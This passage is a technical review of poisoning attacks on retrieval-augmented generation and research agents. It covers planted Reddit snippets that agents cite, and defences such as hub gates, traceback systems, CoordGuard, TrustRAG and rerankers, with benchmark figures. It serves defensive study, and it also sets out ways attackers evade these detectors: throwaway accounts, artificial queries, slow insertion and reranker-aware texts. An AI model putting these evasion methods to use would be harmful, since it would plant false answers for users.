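One study put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit. The same pages kept appearing for differently worded questions, so an attacker could choose a page to target without knowing exactly what users would ask.

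The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words to the snippet from one popular page per topic, without posting anything online. One addition recommended Sol Azteca, a fictitious restaurant near Austin, and an agent's report then called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Planted name in the report | Planted name in the report, if the page was retrieved |
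|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, and the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. The planted name still appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when the agents retrieved an altered page.

All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, and the researchers chose topics on which people value advice from forums. They did not test whether moderators would have removed the comments. The rates could be quite different for current commercial agents, which the researchers could not attack without posting on the live web. They counted these agents' citations instead, and found that user-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% from OpenAI's equivalent, so an operator's choice of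 sources can greatly change its exposure.

These attacks used one passage and did not need to fill the top-k. They would pass a provenance check on the website, because the page really is from Reddit and the attacker's comment is one of many on it. The operator would have to assess each comment's author, who may be using one of many throwaway accounts.

After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said they were already facing such attempts, and they changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements, and a nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

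According to Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, Reddit replied that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a human is behind them. This makes automation harder, but one person could confirm ten accounts unless Reddit also checks that each has a different owner.

A search service could exclude user-written sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, arguing that their scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Their argument is plausible for restaurant advice but less so for a refund deadline, where a forum adds little to the company's own policy.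 Blocking these sites would not have stopped Dark Sourcery's fake support pages on government and university websites.

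## Holding, re-checking and withdrawing documents after arrival

Checking a document's claims and source takes time, especially when a person does it, and the operator must decide whether the document can appear in answers in the meantime. The operator may also have to withdraw an approved document later, because users start asking about a new subject or because someone reports a wrong answer.

### Showing a document before its checks finish

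Some systems make new text searchable immediately and check it afterwards. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu and colleagues designed a protocol that gives each document one of four states and limits how long it can stay searchable without approval.

| State | Can a search return it? | How a document enters this state |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | yes | It arrives and passes a quick initial check |
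| Trusted | yes | It passes the full checks, before or after the deadline |
| Hidden | no | The deadline passes without an approval |
| Revoked | no | The operator or a later alert withdraws it |

A document that fails its checks also drops out of search. The full checks cover source and content, and a document must pass both, so a valid signature alone is not enough. A hidden document that is approved late moves directly to the trusted state, without becoming provisional again.

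Let *T<sub>p</sub>* be the deadline, counted from the moment the document becomes searchable. Let *δ<sub>hide</sub>* be the enforcement delay, which is the time between the deadline and the moment searches stop returning the document. The unvetted exposure *E<sub>u</sub>*, the time a document spends searchable without approval, then has a limit:

$$E_u\le T_p+\delta_{\text{hide}}$$

This works only if the program that hides expired documents does not have to wait for the program that checks them. When both programs shared a queue, a fifty-fold backlog of checks left unapproved documents visible for about 50 times the deadline, compared with about the length of the deadline when the programs ran separately.

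The enforcement delay depends on the database. The search service hides a document almost immediately if it looks up each result's state in a separate table. When Xu and colleagues stored the state in the index of Milvus, an open-source vector database, the delay was usually about 0.3 seconds under its looser consistency settings and sometimes more than 0.4. With a one-second deadline, a delay of more than 0.4 seconds adds over 40% to the longest possible exposure.

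With the separate table, hidden documents still take up places in the initial search results. Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a collection and fetched twice as many documents as they needed. This left too few visible documents for 0.7% of queries when the hidden ones were scattered at random, but for 26% when they were close to the test queries. A coordinated attack would resemble the second case, since its documents cluster around one question. Fetching four times as many documents solved the problem in these tests.

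The limit also applies to each document separately. An attacker who submitted a reworded copy every second could keep one in view most of the time, unless the operator also restricted how much each source could submit.

### Four policies under a backlog

Xu and colleagues compared their protocol with three simpler policies. They built five workloads from 600 newsgroup posts and added planted passages, each a target query followed by assertive filler. To isolate the effect of timing, they used a simulated checker that was always right but fell behind. The table gives the median number of times a search returned a planted passage. The last row shows the results with a one-second deadline.

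| Policy | Planted passages returned | When clean documents first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | immediately |
| Show at once, check later, no deadline | 34 | immediately |
| Check before showing | 0 | after 6.3 seconds |
| Show at once, hide at the deadline | 7 | within 3 milliseconds |

When the checker kept up, the two policies that showed documents before checking them each returned three planted passages, because the checks finished before the deadline. The deadline therefore protects users only when checking is slow.

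Withdrawing documents that have not been re-checked by a deadline also removes clean ones. During the backlog, all six clean documents in each workload reached the deadline before the checker got to them. Five came back, typically after 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still missing when the measurement ended. A longer deadline would reduce these gaps but let through more planted passages. Deadlines of 0.15, 0.3, 1 and 2 seconds let through 1, 3, 7 and 14 of them, respectively.

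Checking documents before showing them looks like the better choice for most knowledge bases. A ferry company loses nothing if its new refund policy becomes searchable 6.3 seconds late. Provisional visibility makes more sense for news or prices, but only if checks usually finish before the deadline. If a person needs a day to review each document, a one-second deadline makes the document available for one second and then hides it until the review is finished.

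Holding documents for longer could also help against coordinated poisoning by letting the operator compare a week's arrivals instead of a single batch. But an attacker can submit documents weeks apart, and the longer hold would delay every legitimate update too.

### After a wrong approval

The deadline no longer matters once a document is trusted. When Xu and colleagues made their simulated checker wrongly approve one, two or three planted passages, the median number of poisoned retrievals rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15, respectively.

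Their real detector, which caught only 4 of 64 planted passages written with an unfamiliar method, made many more mistakes. In a replay of its decisions on 300 arriving documents, it approved 38 planted passages and refused 29 clean documents. All 38 planted passages were still searchable at the end, even under the policy of checking documents before showing them.

Coordinated poisoning is designed to get poisoned documents approved. Deadlines and waiting periods don't remove these documents once they are approved, so the operator needs a way to reconsider approved documents.

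### Re-checking when users ask new questions

The hub gate described earlier counts how many sentinel queries would retrieve a document. If the sentinel queries predate the ferry company's new route, the counts give little information about which documents dominate the results for questions about that route. The system could add some of the passengers' questions as sentinel queries and then repeat the count for each document it has already admitted.

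Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, studied how many of these sentinel questions the system has to add. One question on a new subject is not enough, because the gate flags a document only when several sentinels retrieve it. In a test with 112 artificial hubs, users received the hub a median of 248.5 times before the test ended when the system stopped adding questions once it had covered the subject, compared with 19 times when it kept adding them.

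A simple model explains the lower figure. Suppose the gate removes a document once *τ* sentinels retrieve it, and *c*<sub>0</sub> sentinels already do. The deficit is the number still missing:

$$d=\max(\tau-c_0,\,0)$$

The system handles new queries as follows.

1. It answers the first *m* queries normally while it works out that users have moved to a new subject. *H* of these queries return the hub.
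2. It then answers each further query and adds it as a sentinel. Each one that returns the hub reduces the deficit by one.
3. It removes the hub when the deficit reaches zero.

Users therefore receive the hub *H* times in the first step and *d* times in the second, a total of *H* + *d*. If only *K* queries in the whole sequence would return the hub and *K* is smaller than that total, the sequence ends before the system can remove it, and users receive it all *K* times. For any deficit above zero, the number of times users receive the hub is

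$$E_s=\min(K,\,H+d)$$

Pathak illustrates this with eight queries, of which the first two serve only to detect the new subject. The deficit starts at three.

| Query | Would it return the hub? | What the system does | Times users have received the hub | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | observes | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | no | observes | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | yes | adds a sentinel | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | no | adds a sentinel | 2 | 2 |
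| 5 | yes | adds a sentinel | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | yes | adds a sentinel, removes the hub | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | no | – | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | yes | – | 4 | 0 |

Here *K* is 5, *H* is 1 and *d* is 3, so the formula gives min(5, 4) = 4. The hub is gone before the eighth query, which would have returned it.

The model fits Pathak's tests on four collections of real questions. The system observed five queries before adding any, so the expected number of appearances is five times the share of queries that return the hub, plus the deficit. For Natural Questions, this gives 5 × 0.84 + 11 = 15.2, and the measured average was 14.9. The other three predictions were also within 0.5 of the measured averages.

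The formula assumes that monitoring detects every hub appearance that users see and that each one supplies a new sentinel. It does not limit how many appearances an approximate index can hide from the monitor. In a store of 8.8 million passages, one index found 46% of the true top ten results on average but never supplied enough evidence to remove the hub, while another found 28% and supplied enough every time. Average search accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether the gate will work. In the main series of tests, Pathak solved the problem by using exact search for monitoring while users still received approximate results.

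### Lowering a hub's score instead

A system can also leave a hub in the collection and lower its score during searches. Pathak tested two such corrections, NNN and QB-Norm, which use reference queries to reduce the scores of documents that attract too many queries. On biomedical questions, the counting rule stopped the hub after 17 appearances, while versions of the two corrections allowed 42 to 45.

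Pathak chose the settings for the corrections knowing the hub and the full list of queries, which should have helped the corrections perform better. But the corrections also had to keep the original best result in the top ten for at least 99.9% of harmless queries, whereas the counting rule was limited in how many harmless documents it could flag. Because these limits differ, the comparison does not show which method stops more appearances for the same loss of useful results.

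### The loss of search quality

Pathak measured that loss for the counting rule with nDCG@10, a standard score for a ranked list of ten results. Human judges first grade how relevant each document is to a query. If the result in place *i* has grade *g<sub>i</sub>*, the list earns

$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

A relevant document counts in full in first place, half as much in third place and even less below that. Dividing the list's total score by that of the best possible list gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1.

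The test used three samples of 3,000 documents from a COVID-19 collection and a repeating cycle of 50 queries. Documents arrived while the system was answering queries, and a hub arrived halfway through. The gate acted on any document retrieved by six of the sentinels, which numbered at most 40. Admission control refused such documents on arrival, and revocation removed them later. The losses below are relative to the same system without a gate.

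| Policy | Times users received the hub | Quality loss with the hub | Quality loss without any hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,208 | – | – |
| Admission control | 0 | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| Revocation | 1 | 45.4% | 46.2% |
| Both | 0 | 45.3% | 46.2% |

The gate suppressed the hub almost completely, but search quality fell about as much without an attack as with one. With revocation, 97% of the documents were still in the collection at the end. Yet 64% of the relevant results users would have received without the gate came from documents the gate had excluded at the time. As in Pathak and Sharma's earlier tests, the gate tended to flag the documents that users needed most.

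Admission control had no effect when the whole collection was in place before the system had any sentinels. Revocation still reduced the hub's appearances from about 2,160 to 166, but quality fell by 33%.

Lowering the threshold to four sentinels emptied the collection when both controls were active. Once fewer than ten documents remain, each appears in every sentinel's top ten, so the rule removes them all and rejects any new ones. An operator could avoid this by ignoring sentinels that return fewer than ten documents, although that would change how quickly the gate detects hubs in a new collection.

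The exact losses may not carry over to other systems. Pathak took the thresholds from earlier development work and did not adjust them for these samples. All 50 queries concerned one disease, so a useful overview could easily match six of them. Even without a gate, the quality scores were only about 0.03, partly because the best possible list included relevant documents missing from the samples. In an earlier test on 910 documents chosen with the queries in mind, a comparable gate excluded only 0.22% of the relevant results. But with no attack, the six-sentinel threshold still reduced search quality by 31% to 37% for a second embedding model, E5. An operator should measure the loss on its own collection before letting such a rule remove anything automatically.

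Pathak's tests used a single attack vector, placed at the centre of the document collection, and did not generate any answers. They did not include a coordinated set of planted texts, and the counting rule has an obvious weakness against such a set. The full system ignores repeats of a question, so a thousand passengers who all type "refund deadline" add only one sentinel. A planted text that matches three wordings of that question would stay below a threshold of four, however often users received it. The system could add dozens of refund questions as sentinels, but the rule might then remove the genuine refund policy before any attack began.

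### Withdrawing by source, batch or item

An operator with evidence of an attack can withdraw documents directly. Xu and colleagues store each document's lineage, which includes its source, upload batch and original file. The operator can then withdraw everything from one source or batch, or only certain items, without rebuilding the index.

| Scope | Share of planted documents removed | Collateral removal of clean documents |
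|---|---|---|
| Source | 100% | about 83% |
| Batch | 100% | about 43% |
| Item | 100% | 0% |

These figures come from one test workload and depend on its mix of clean and planted documents. The 0% also assumes that the operator knows exactly which items are harmful. Without that knowledge, the operator may withdraw too few items and leave related planted documents in place, so Xu and colleagues advise choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence supports.

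If an attacker spreads ten planted documents over ten accounts and several weeks, withdrawing everything from one account or one batch would remove only one of them. The other nine could still rank in the top ten results.

Withdrawal also differs from deletion because a withdrawn document may remain in the index's storage and in backups. Restoring a backup could bring it back, so Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of every withdrawal for as long as any copy exists, though they did not test restoring a system. They also found that when they stored the state in the index of a small version of Milvus, 29% to 48% of searches just after the update still returned withdrawn documents, while none did when they used the separate state table.

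### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

To withdraw individual documents, the operator must find them, and a wrong answer is a useful place to start. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for doing this. It needs the user's question and the wrong answer, which a user can submit through a feedback button.

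1. The system retrieves the top-k documents for the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each document tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. It sets aside each document that does and retrieves replacements.
4. It repeats these steps until it has found *k* documents that do not support the answer.

The repetition matters against a coordinated attack. If the attacker has planted 15 documents and the system retrieves 10 at a time, removing the first 10 lets the other 5 move up, and the next round catches them.

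In tests with three attacks and three question collections, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of documents correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the attacker inserted the correct answer into the planted text or added a sentence stating that the text would lead the model to the correct answer.

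Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found somewhat lower detection rates in an independent comparison, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. They reimplemented RAGForensics with three smaller language models and tested it on *PoisonedRAG*, where it detected 85% to 99% of attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. They were comparing it with their own method, but the detection rates are plausible for models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

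### Scoring each document's responsibility

RAGForensics relies on a language model's output, which instructions hidden in a document can influence. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces RAGOrigin, which measures each document's effect instead.

RAGOrigin ranks the stored documents by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of *k*. It gives each group to the language model in turn and checks whether the model repeats the wrong answer. The search ends when half of the groups tested so far have failed to reproduce that answer. If *k* is five and ten planted texts rank highest, the first two groups reproduce the answer and the next two do not, so RAGOrigin examines 20 documents.

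It then gives each document *u* three scores:

- ES(*u*) is the similarity between the document's embedding and the question's.
- SC(*u*) measures how well a language model can predict the question after reading the document.
- GC(*u*) measures how probable the model considers the wrong answer after reading only that document.

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is their mean:

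$$\mathrm{RS}(u)=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(u)+\overline{\mathrm{SC}}(u)+\overline{\mathrm{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

A clustering algorithm divides the documents into two groups, and RAGOrigin treats the group with the higher average as planted, so the operator does not have to set a threshold.

The table shows how often five attacks succeeded on Natural Questions before and after the researchers removed the documents each system had identified. The last four are meant to make the model refuse to answer.

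| Attack | No removal | After RAGForensics | After RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 97% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 93% | 93% | 0% |

RAGForensics missed 79% of the texts planted in the Phantom attack on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in the texts that misled the judging model. Both systems worked well against documents that only make a false claim, as in the ferry example.

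Across nine attacks and five collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine documents and missed at most 1% of planted ones. It took about two seconds per wrong answer on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. It also worked when the researchers added ten relevant documents per question after the wrong answer but before the investigation.

Another test resembled coordinated poisoning. The researchers planted pairs of texts that produced the false answer only when the model read both. RAGOrigin still classified 96% to 100% of documents correctly.

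RAGOrigin had to look beyond the retrieved documents. When restricted to the top five, it missed 48% of the *PoisonedRAG* texts, probably because the attacker's texts filled most or all of those places, so the clustering algorithm had to split planted texts into two groups and marked one as clean.

The results may overstate performance against subtler attacks. Like the *PoisonedRAG* texts, the planted pairs begin with the target question, which makes it very easy for a language model to predict the question from the text. This raises the second score for the documents RAGOrigin is meant to find. Neither traceback study tested fluent documents that leave out the question and whose vectors are as far apart as Pathak and Sharma's.

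### Support is not proof of poisoning

Traceback finds the documents that support a reported answer but doesn't check whether the answer is wrong, so an attacker could abuse it by reporting a correct one. If someone complains that the ferry company's real 30-day refund deadline is false, either system could identify the genuine policy as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in RAGOrigin and recommend that a person confirm each case before the operator removes anything.

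Honest reports can mislead the system too, because language models make mistakes without any poisoning. RAGOrigin suggests asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the fault probably lies with the model, and this test correctly identified 97% of such cases. With RAGForensics, the operator can remove the suspected documents and ask again to see whether the error persists. Neither test can distinguish a planted document from an honest but outdated one, because either can cause an error that disappears when the document is removed.

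Removing a whole document can also discard useful text, for example if an insider changed one sentence in a long policy. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It logs each prompt, hides parts of the retrieved text and reruns the model to see whether the wrong answer disappears. It narrows the search from a passage to a sentence and then to a phrase.

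Cui and Liu scored how closely the characters each method selected matched the planted ones, with 1 for a perfect match. RAGCharacter averaged 0.86 to 0.98 across five attacks on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. Their version of RAGForensics, adapted to quote the planted text, scored only 0.36 to 0.72 on Natural Questions.

This approach works better against a single altered sentence than against a complete takeover. If ten planted texts give the same deadline and one is hidden, the other nine can still produce the same answer. RAGCharacter normally stops after three rounds of hiding text, so it might find only some of the planted texts. The operator could use RAGCharacter to identify the false claim, then search the collection for other documents that repeat it.

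All of these investigations begin only after someone questions an answer. A passenger who is told on the fourth day that the deadline was three days may give up on the refund and never report the answer. If one in 50 misled passengers complained, 50 on average would have received the wrong deadline by the first complaint.

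## Detecting poisoning from the query and what it retrieves

Once people use the system, its query log shows which questions retrieve the same documents. Pathak and Sharma base their alternative to ingestion filtering on that log. Most other query-time detectors examine only the documents retrieved for a single question.

### Who else retrieves these documents?

Pathak and Sharma's demand detector combines two signals, recency and demand concentration. Recency is the share of a query's top-k results that entered the knowledge base within a recent window. Demand concentration measures how few distinct queries retrieve the same cluster of new documents. The detector flags a query if new documents dominate its results and hardly any other query retrieves them.

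Suppose the ferry company uploads its 40 pages about a new route the same week an attacker plants ten texts about the refund deadline. The figures below are invented.

| | Legitimate upload | Planted texts |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger's question | "Can I take my dog on the new route?" | "How long do I have to claim a refund for a cancelled crossing?" |
| New documents in the top ten | 9 | 10 |
| Other queries that retrieve the same cluster | 60, about fares, parking, timetables and pets | none |
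| Result | not flagged | flagged |

A filter based on recency alone would flag both the planted texts and the legitimate texts about a new route. The range of questions distinguishes them, because passengers ask many different questions about a new route, while the planted texts all target a single question.

Pathak and Sharma tested the detector on attacks against 300 target queries, alongside 300 legitimate uploads on new topics. It caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate and flagged none of the 714 harmless queries that retrieved new legitimate documents. Since it caught all 300 attacks, its true recall under the same conditions is very likely above 99%.

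### Comparing 100% with 4.2%

Pathak and Sharma contrast this result with the 4.2% of attacks that their best ingestion classifier caught at the same false-positive rate. But the attacker in the ingestion test had arranged the documents to get past the filters, while the attacker in the demand detector test did nothing to evade the detector. All the planted documents were new and each group served one query, which are the two things the detector measures. A fair comparison would give the attacker full knowledge of the demand detector, as Pathak and Sharma did with the hub gate.

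The harmless cases differed too. The 4.2% comes from a comparison with legitimate batches that the researchers had moved, whereas in the demand test there were real queries about the uploads, though perhaps not many. If the 714 harmless queries were all the queries about the 300 uploads, each upload averaged only 2.4, and a planted cluster that served three questions might have looked much like a legitimate one.

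The experiment does support the narrower claim that demand contains information that embeddings lack. It is still unknown how much of that advantage would remain if the attacker knew about the detector.

### Four ways to weaken the signal

Pathak and Sharma concede that an attacker could respond in four ways:

- aim at a popular question, where real users supply the demand, and accept only part of the top-k
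- spread the false claim over several questions that people already ask
- add the documents slowly, so that some of them no longer count as new
- send queries to create artificial demand for the planted documents

Popular questions are a serious gap because they are attractive targets. The scammers behind Dark Sourcery went after customer-support enquiries to large brands, which people make every day. Counting each wording of a question as a separate query will make a popular target appear to have plenty of demand, but grouping the wordings together will make a legitimate document that answers one common question appear to have very little.

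A longer window would catch slower attacks but make recency less informative. If a knowledge base replaces a random 5% of its documents each month, 5% of the collection counts as new with a one-month window and 46% with a one-year window.

An operator could guard against artificial demand by counting users instead of queries. That brings back the identity problem, since an attacker with 50 accounts can pass as 50 passengers.

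### Rare but honest questions

The detector also has a cold-start problem. When the first passenger asks about dogs on the new route, the system retrieves nine new documents that no earlier query has retrieved, which looks like an attack. The system can't answer the question if it withholds those documents, but if it serves them while it waits for more queries, a real attack would succeed against the first users who ask.

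The problem soon passes for subjects that people ask about often. Suppose the detector clears a cluster once five different queries have retrieved it. The pages about the new route would be cleared in under three hours if they attracted 50 different questions a day. A page on transporting beehives, which attracts two questions a year, would take two and a half years. In practice it would leave the recency window before then, but so would a planted document of the same age. Pathak and Sharma report no results for legitimate uploads that hardly anyone asks about, which are the hardest cases for a detector that relies on demand.

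They propose running the detector as a monitor that periodically checks recent retrievals, using the query log and the date each document arrived. This adds no delay to uploads. But unless the operator runs the check before each answer, some users will receive the false answer before the monitor flags it.

### A tight group close to the question

A detector that examines only the retrieved documents needs no query log, so it can work from the first question. Li and colleagues built one called CoordGuard, which looks for a group of documents that are close to both the question and one another.

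1. It measures each document's similarity to the question, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and the similarity between each pair of documents, *S<sub>ij</sub>*.
2. It multiplies each pair's similarity by the lower of their two similarities to the question:

$$W_{ij}=S_{ij}\,\min(s_i,s_j)$$

3. It subtracts the median of these values from each one and divides by their median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical pair lies from the median.
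4. It links the pairs that score above 1. Linked documents form groups of two or more.
5. It scores each group *C* by multiplying the group's average similarity to itself, its average similarity to the question, and a term that grows with its size:

$$\Phi(C)=\overline{S}_C\;\overline{s}_C\;\log(1+|C|)$$

Suppose the top five documents for the refund question include three planted texts. The weighted similarity is about 0.76 for the three planted pairs and between 0.38 and 0.47 for the other seven pairs. If the median is 0.45 and the typical deviation is 0.045, the planted pairs are almost seven deviations above the median, and no other pair is more than half a deviation above it. CoordGuard therefore links only the three planted texts. If their average similarity is 0.90 to each other and 0.85 to the question, their score is 0.90 × 0.85 × log 4, or about 1.06.

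CoordGuard can remove the highest-scoring group every time, or only when the group's score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires harmless queries but no examples of poisoned text.

### What CoordGuard gains and loses

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, with three planted passages per question and a top-k of five. They repeated the retrieval with four random seeds and used Qwen2.5-7B to answer the questions. The attack success rates below cover only the 3,764 cases in which at least one planted passage reached the top five.

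| Defence | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| Always remove, E5 embeddings | 19.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Always remove, Contriever embeddings | 25.4% | 22.4% | 21.1% |
| Remove above a threshold, Contriever embeddings | 31.5% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

With E5 embeddings, always removing the group stopped most attacks but lost two-fifths of the correct answers when there was no attack. This mode barely distinguishes harmless queries from poisoned ones, since it removed documents for 90% of harmless queries and 92% of poisoned ones.

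The threshold makes CoordGuard more selective but also makes it miss many attacks. With E5 embeddings and a threshold that triggered on about 10% of harmless queries, it acted on only 51% of attacked ones. Across seven embedding models, the score's AUC ranged from 0.657 to 0.740. As at ingestion, the difficulty is that genuine documents about a single fact also lie close together. The ferry company's refund policy, its summary and its answer to a common question could easily form such a group. In 80% of the harmless queries where CoordGuard lowered accuracy, the answer came from a single source whose passages formed the group that CoordGuard removed.

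A false alarm does less damage at query time than at ingestion because it removes evidence from one answer but leaves the documents in the knowledge base. The damage also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, always removing the group lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points when there was no attack, and it cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%.

Removing poison does not guarantee a correct answer. Li and colleagues examined the questions on which the undefended system had given the attacker's answer. With CoordGuard always active, the system answered 21% of them correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 12%, abstained on 6% and gave a different wrong answer to 61%.

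The method is weakest against a single planted passage because there is no other planted passage to group it with. In the experiment that kept the question and genuine evidence fixed, the attack still succeeded 21% of the time with one planted passage, compared with 7% with two and 8% with three. In an undefended system, by contrast, additional planted passages help the attacker.

Several attempts to evade CoordGuard had only modest success. Less closely coordinated passages raised attack success to 29%. Choosing among candidate passages to lower the group's score raised attack success from 18.0% to 21.9%. Giving each passage a different argument for the same false answer made no real difference, since every passage still had to be close to the question. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the text against the complete defended system, or texts scattered as widely as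 Pathak and Sharma's constructed vectors.

### TrustRAG

CoordGuard builds on an earlier assumption from *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) that texts written to give the same false answer to one question will lie closer together than genuine results do. TrustRAG works in two stages.

In the first, TrustRAG divides the retrieved documents into two groups using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It removes a group if its embeddings are unusually similar, using a cosine threshold of 0.85. It also checks how much the documents' wording overlaps, to avoid discarding genuine documents that were grouped with a single planted text.

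In the second stage, a language model generates information about the question from its training. It compares this with the remaining documents, leaves out those that seem irrelevant or manipulative, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker planted one to five texts, and the system retrieved five documents.

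| Texts planted | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The first stage deliberately lets a single planted text through, because it would otherwise risk removing genuine documents, so the second stage has to catch it. The results do not depend on the repeated question that made many *PoisonedRAG* passages easy to detect, because Zhou and colleagues left it out of their main tests. They also varied the style and argument of the planted texts, and attack success with another model stayed between 1% and 9%.

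Li and colleagues got much worse results when they tested TrustRAG against their own attack. The attacker still succeeded 31% of the time after the first stage and 27% after both. Even with no attack, the second stage reduced accuracy from 29.9% to 21.7%.

A likely reason is that the models could answer far more of the questions from memory in one study than in the other. Without any documents, Llama answered 70% of Zhou and colleagues' Natural Questions queries correctly, while Qwen answered only 15.5% correctly in Li and colleagues' test. Checking documents against the model's memory works well for famous facts but is much less useful for a ferry company's refund deadline, which was probably not in the model's training data.

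### Keeping the cluster, ranking the graph

A tight cluster of retrieved documents can also look like reliable evidence. SeCon-RAG divides the documents into two groups, as TrustRAG does, but keeps the more consistent one, which Li and colleagues found was often the attacker's. CoordGuard uses nearly the same geometry but treats a tight cluster as a sign of poisoning. In a test of 977 cases where planted text reached the top five, attack success was 40.7% with SeCon-RAG and 15.3% with CoordGuard.

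GRADA treats the documents as a network in which similar documents have stronger links. It ranks them with PageRank, which gives a high score to a document with strong links to other high-scoring documents. It can combine this score with each document's similarity to the question. The approach makes sense if a planted document resembles the question but has little in common with the genuine results. That reasoning is weaker for coordinated documents, because they also resemble one another and can raise each other's scores.

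In the same test, the attack succeeded 24.5% of the time when GRADA used only the links between documents, and 35.2% when it gave full weight to similarity to the question. Li and colleagues explain that the attacker's documents have to be similar to the question. Their comparison favours the conditions they designed CoordGuard for, so it does not establish how GRADA performs against a single planted document. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds feedback to the relations between documents, so the ranking can use evidence from outside the retrieved set.

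RAGDefender, from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), filters the retrieved documents with lightweight machine learning and needs no additional model training or inference. It therefore depends on planted passages differing from genuine ones in features that require little computation. It does not require most passages to be genuine. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one, RAGDefender cut attack success against Gemini from 89% to as low as 2%, compared with 24% for another defence, Discern-and-Answer, and 69% for voting across documents.

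### What a reranker removes

Rerankers, which many retrieval systems already use, can also filter out some attacks. They process the question and a document together instead of comparing two separate embeddings. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers on 1,000 ordinary questions from each collection, without any poisoned text. The system retrieved 100 candidates, reranked them and kept the best five.

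Yang and colleagues also appended the user's question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage planted texts gain by repeating the question.

The table gives attack success on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B and a reranker called MiniLM. The attacker planted five documents per question.

| Attack | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% |
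| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False text written without regard to retrieval | 37.0% | 27.6% |

The reranker also raised accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4% when there was no attack, whereas most other filters lower it. But its protection depends heavily on how the attacker writes the text. It was least effective against plain false text that didn't rely on tricks to rank highly. A reranker scores passages by relevance, so a fluent passage that directly answers the question can score well even if the answer is false.

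Yang and colleagues then designed an attack that accounts for the reranker. It succeeded 63.0% of the time when the attacker had no access to the system's models, and 72.2% when the attacker knew the reranker. The version that used the reranker succeeded 58.6% of the time even with one planted document. Texts prepared for one reranker often worked against another. On HotpotQA, the success rate fell only from 72.8% to 65.8% when the researchers switched rerankers.

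TrustRAG reduced the stronger attack's success from 72.2% to 48.0%, and rewording the user's question reduced it to 63.8%. A reranker is worth using because it improves ordinary answers and blocks cruder attacks, but operators should not rely on it to stop an attacker who has prepared for it.

### The 2025 benchmark and what has changed

Defences are hard to compare when each paper uses its own attacks. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark tested seven defences against 13 attacks under the same conditions, with five retrieved documents and GPT-4o mini as the default model. The table covers *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions, with an attacker who has no access to the retriever.

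| Defence | Attack success | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% |
| Reword the question | 62% | 25% |
| Filter by perplexity | 60% | 27% |
| Filter by embedding length | 61% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% |
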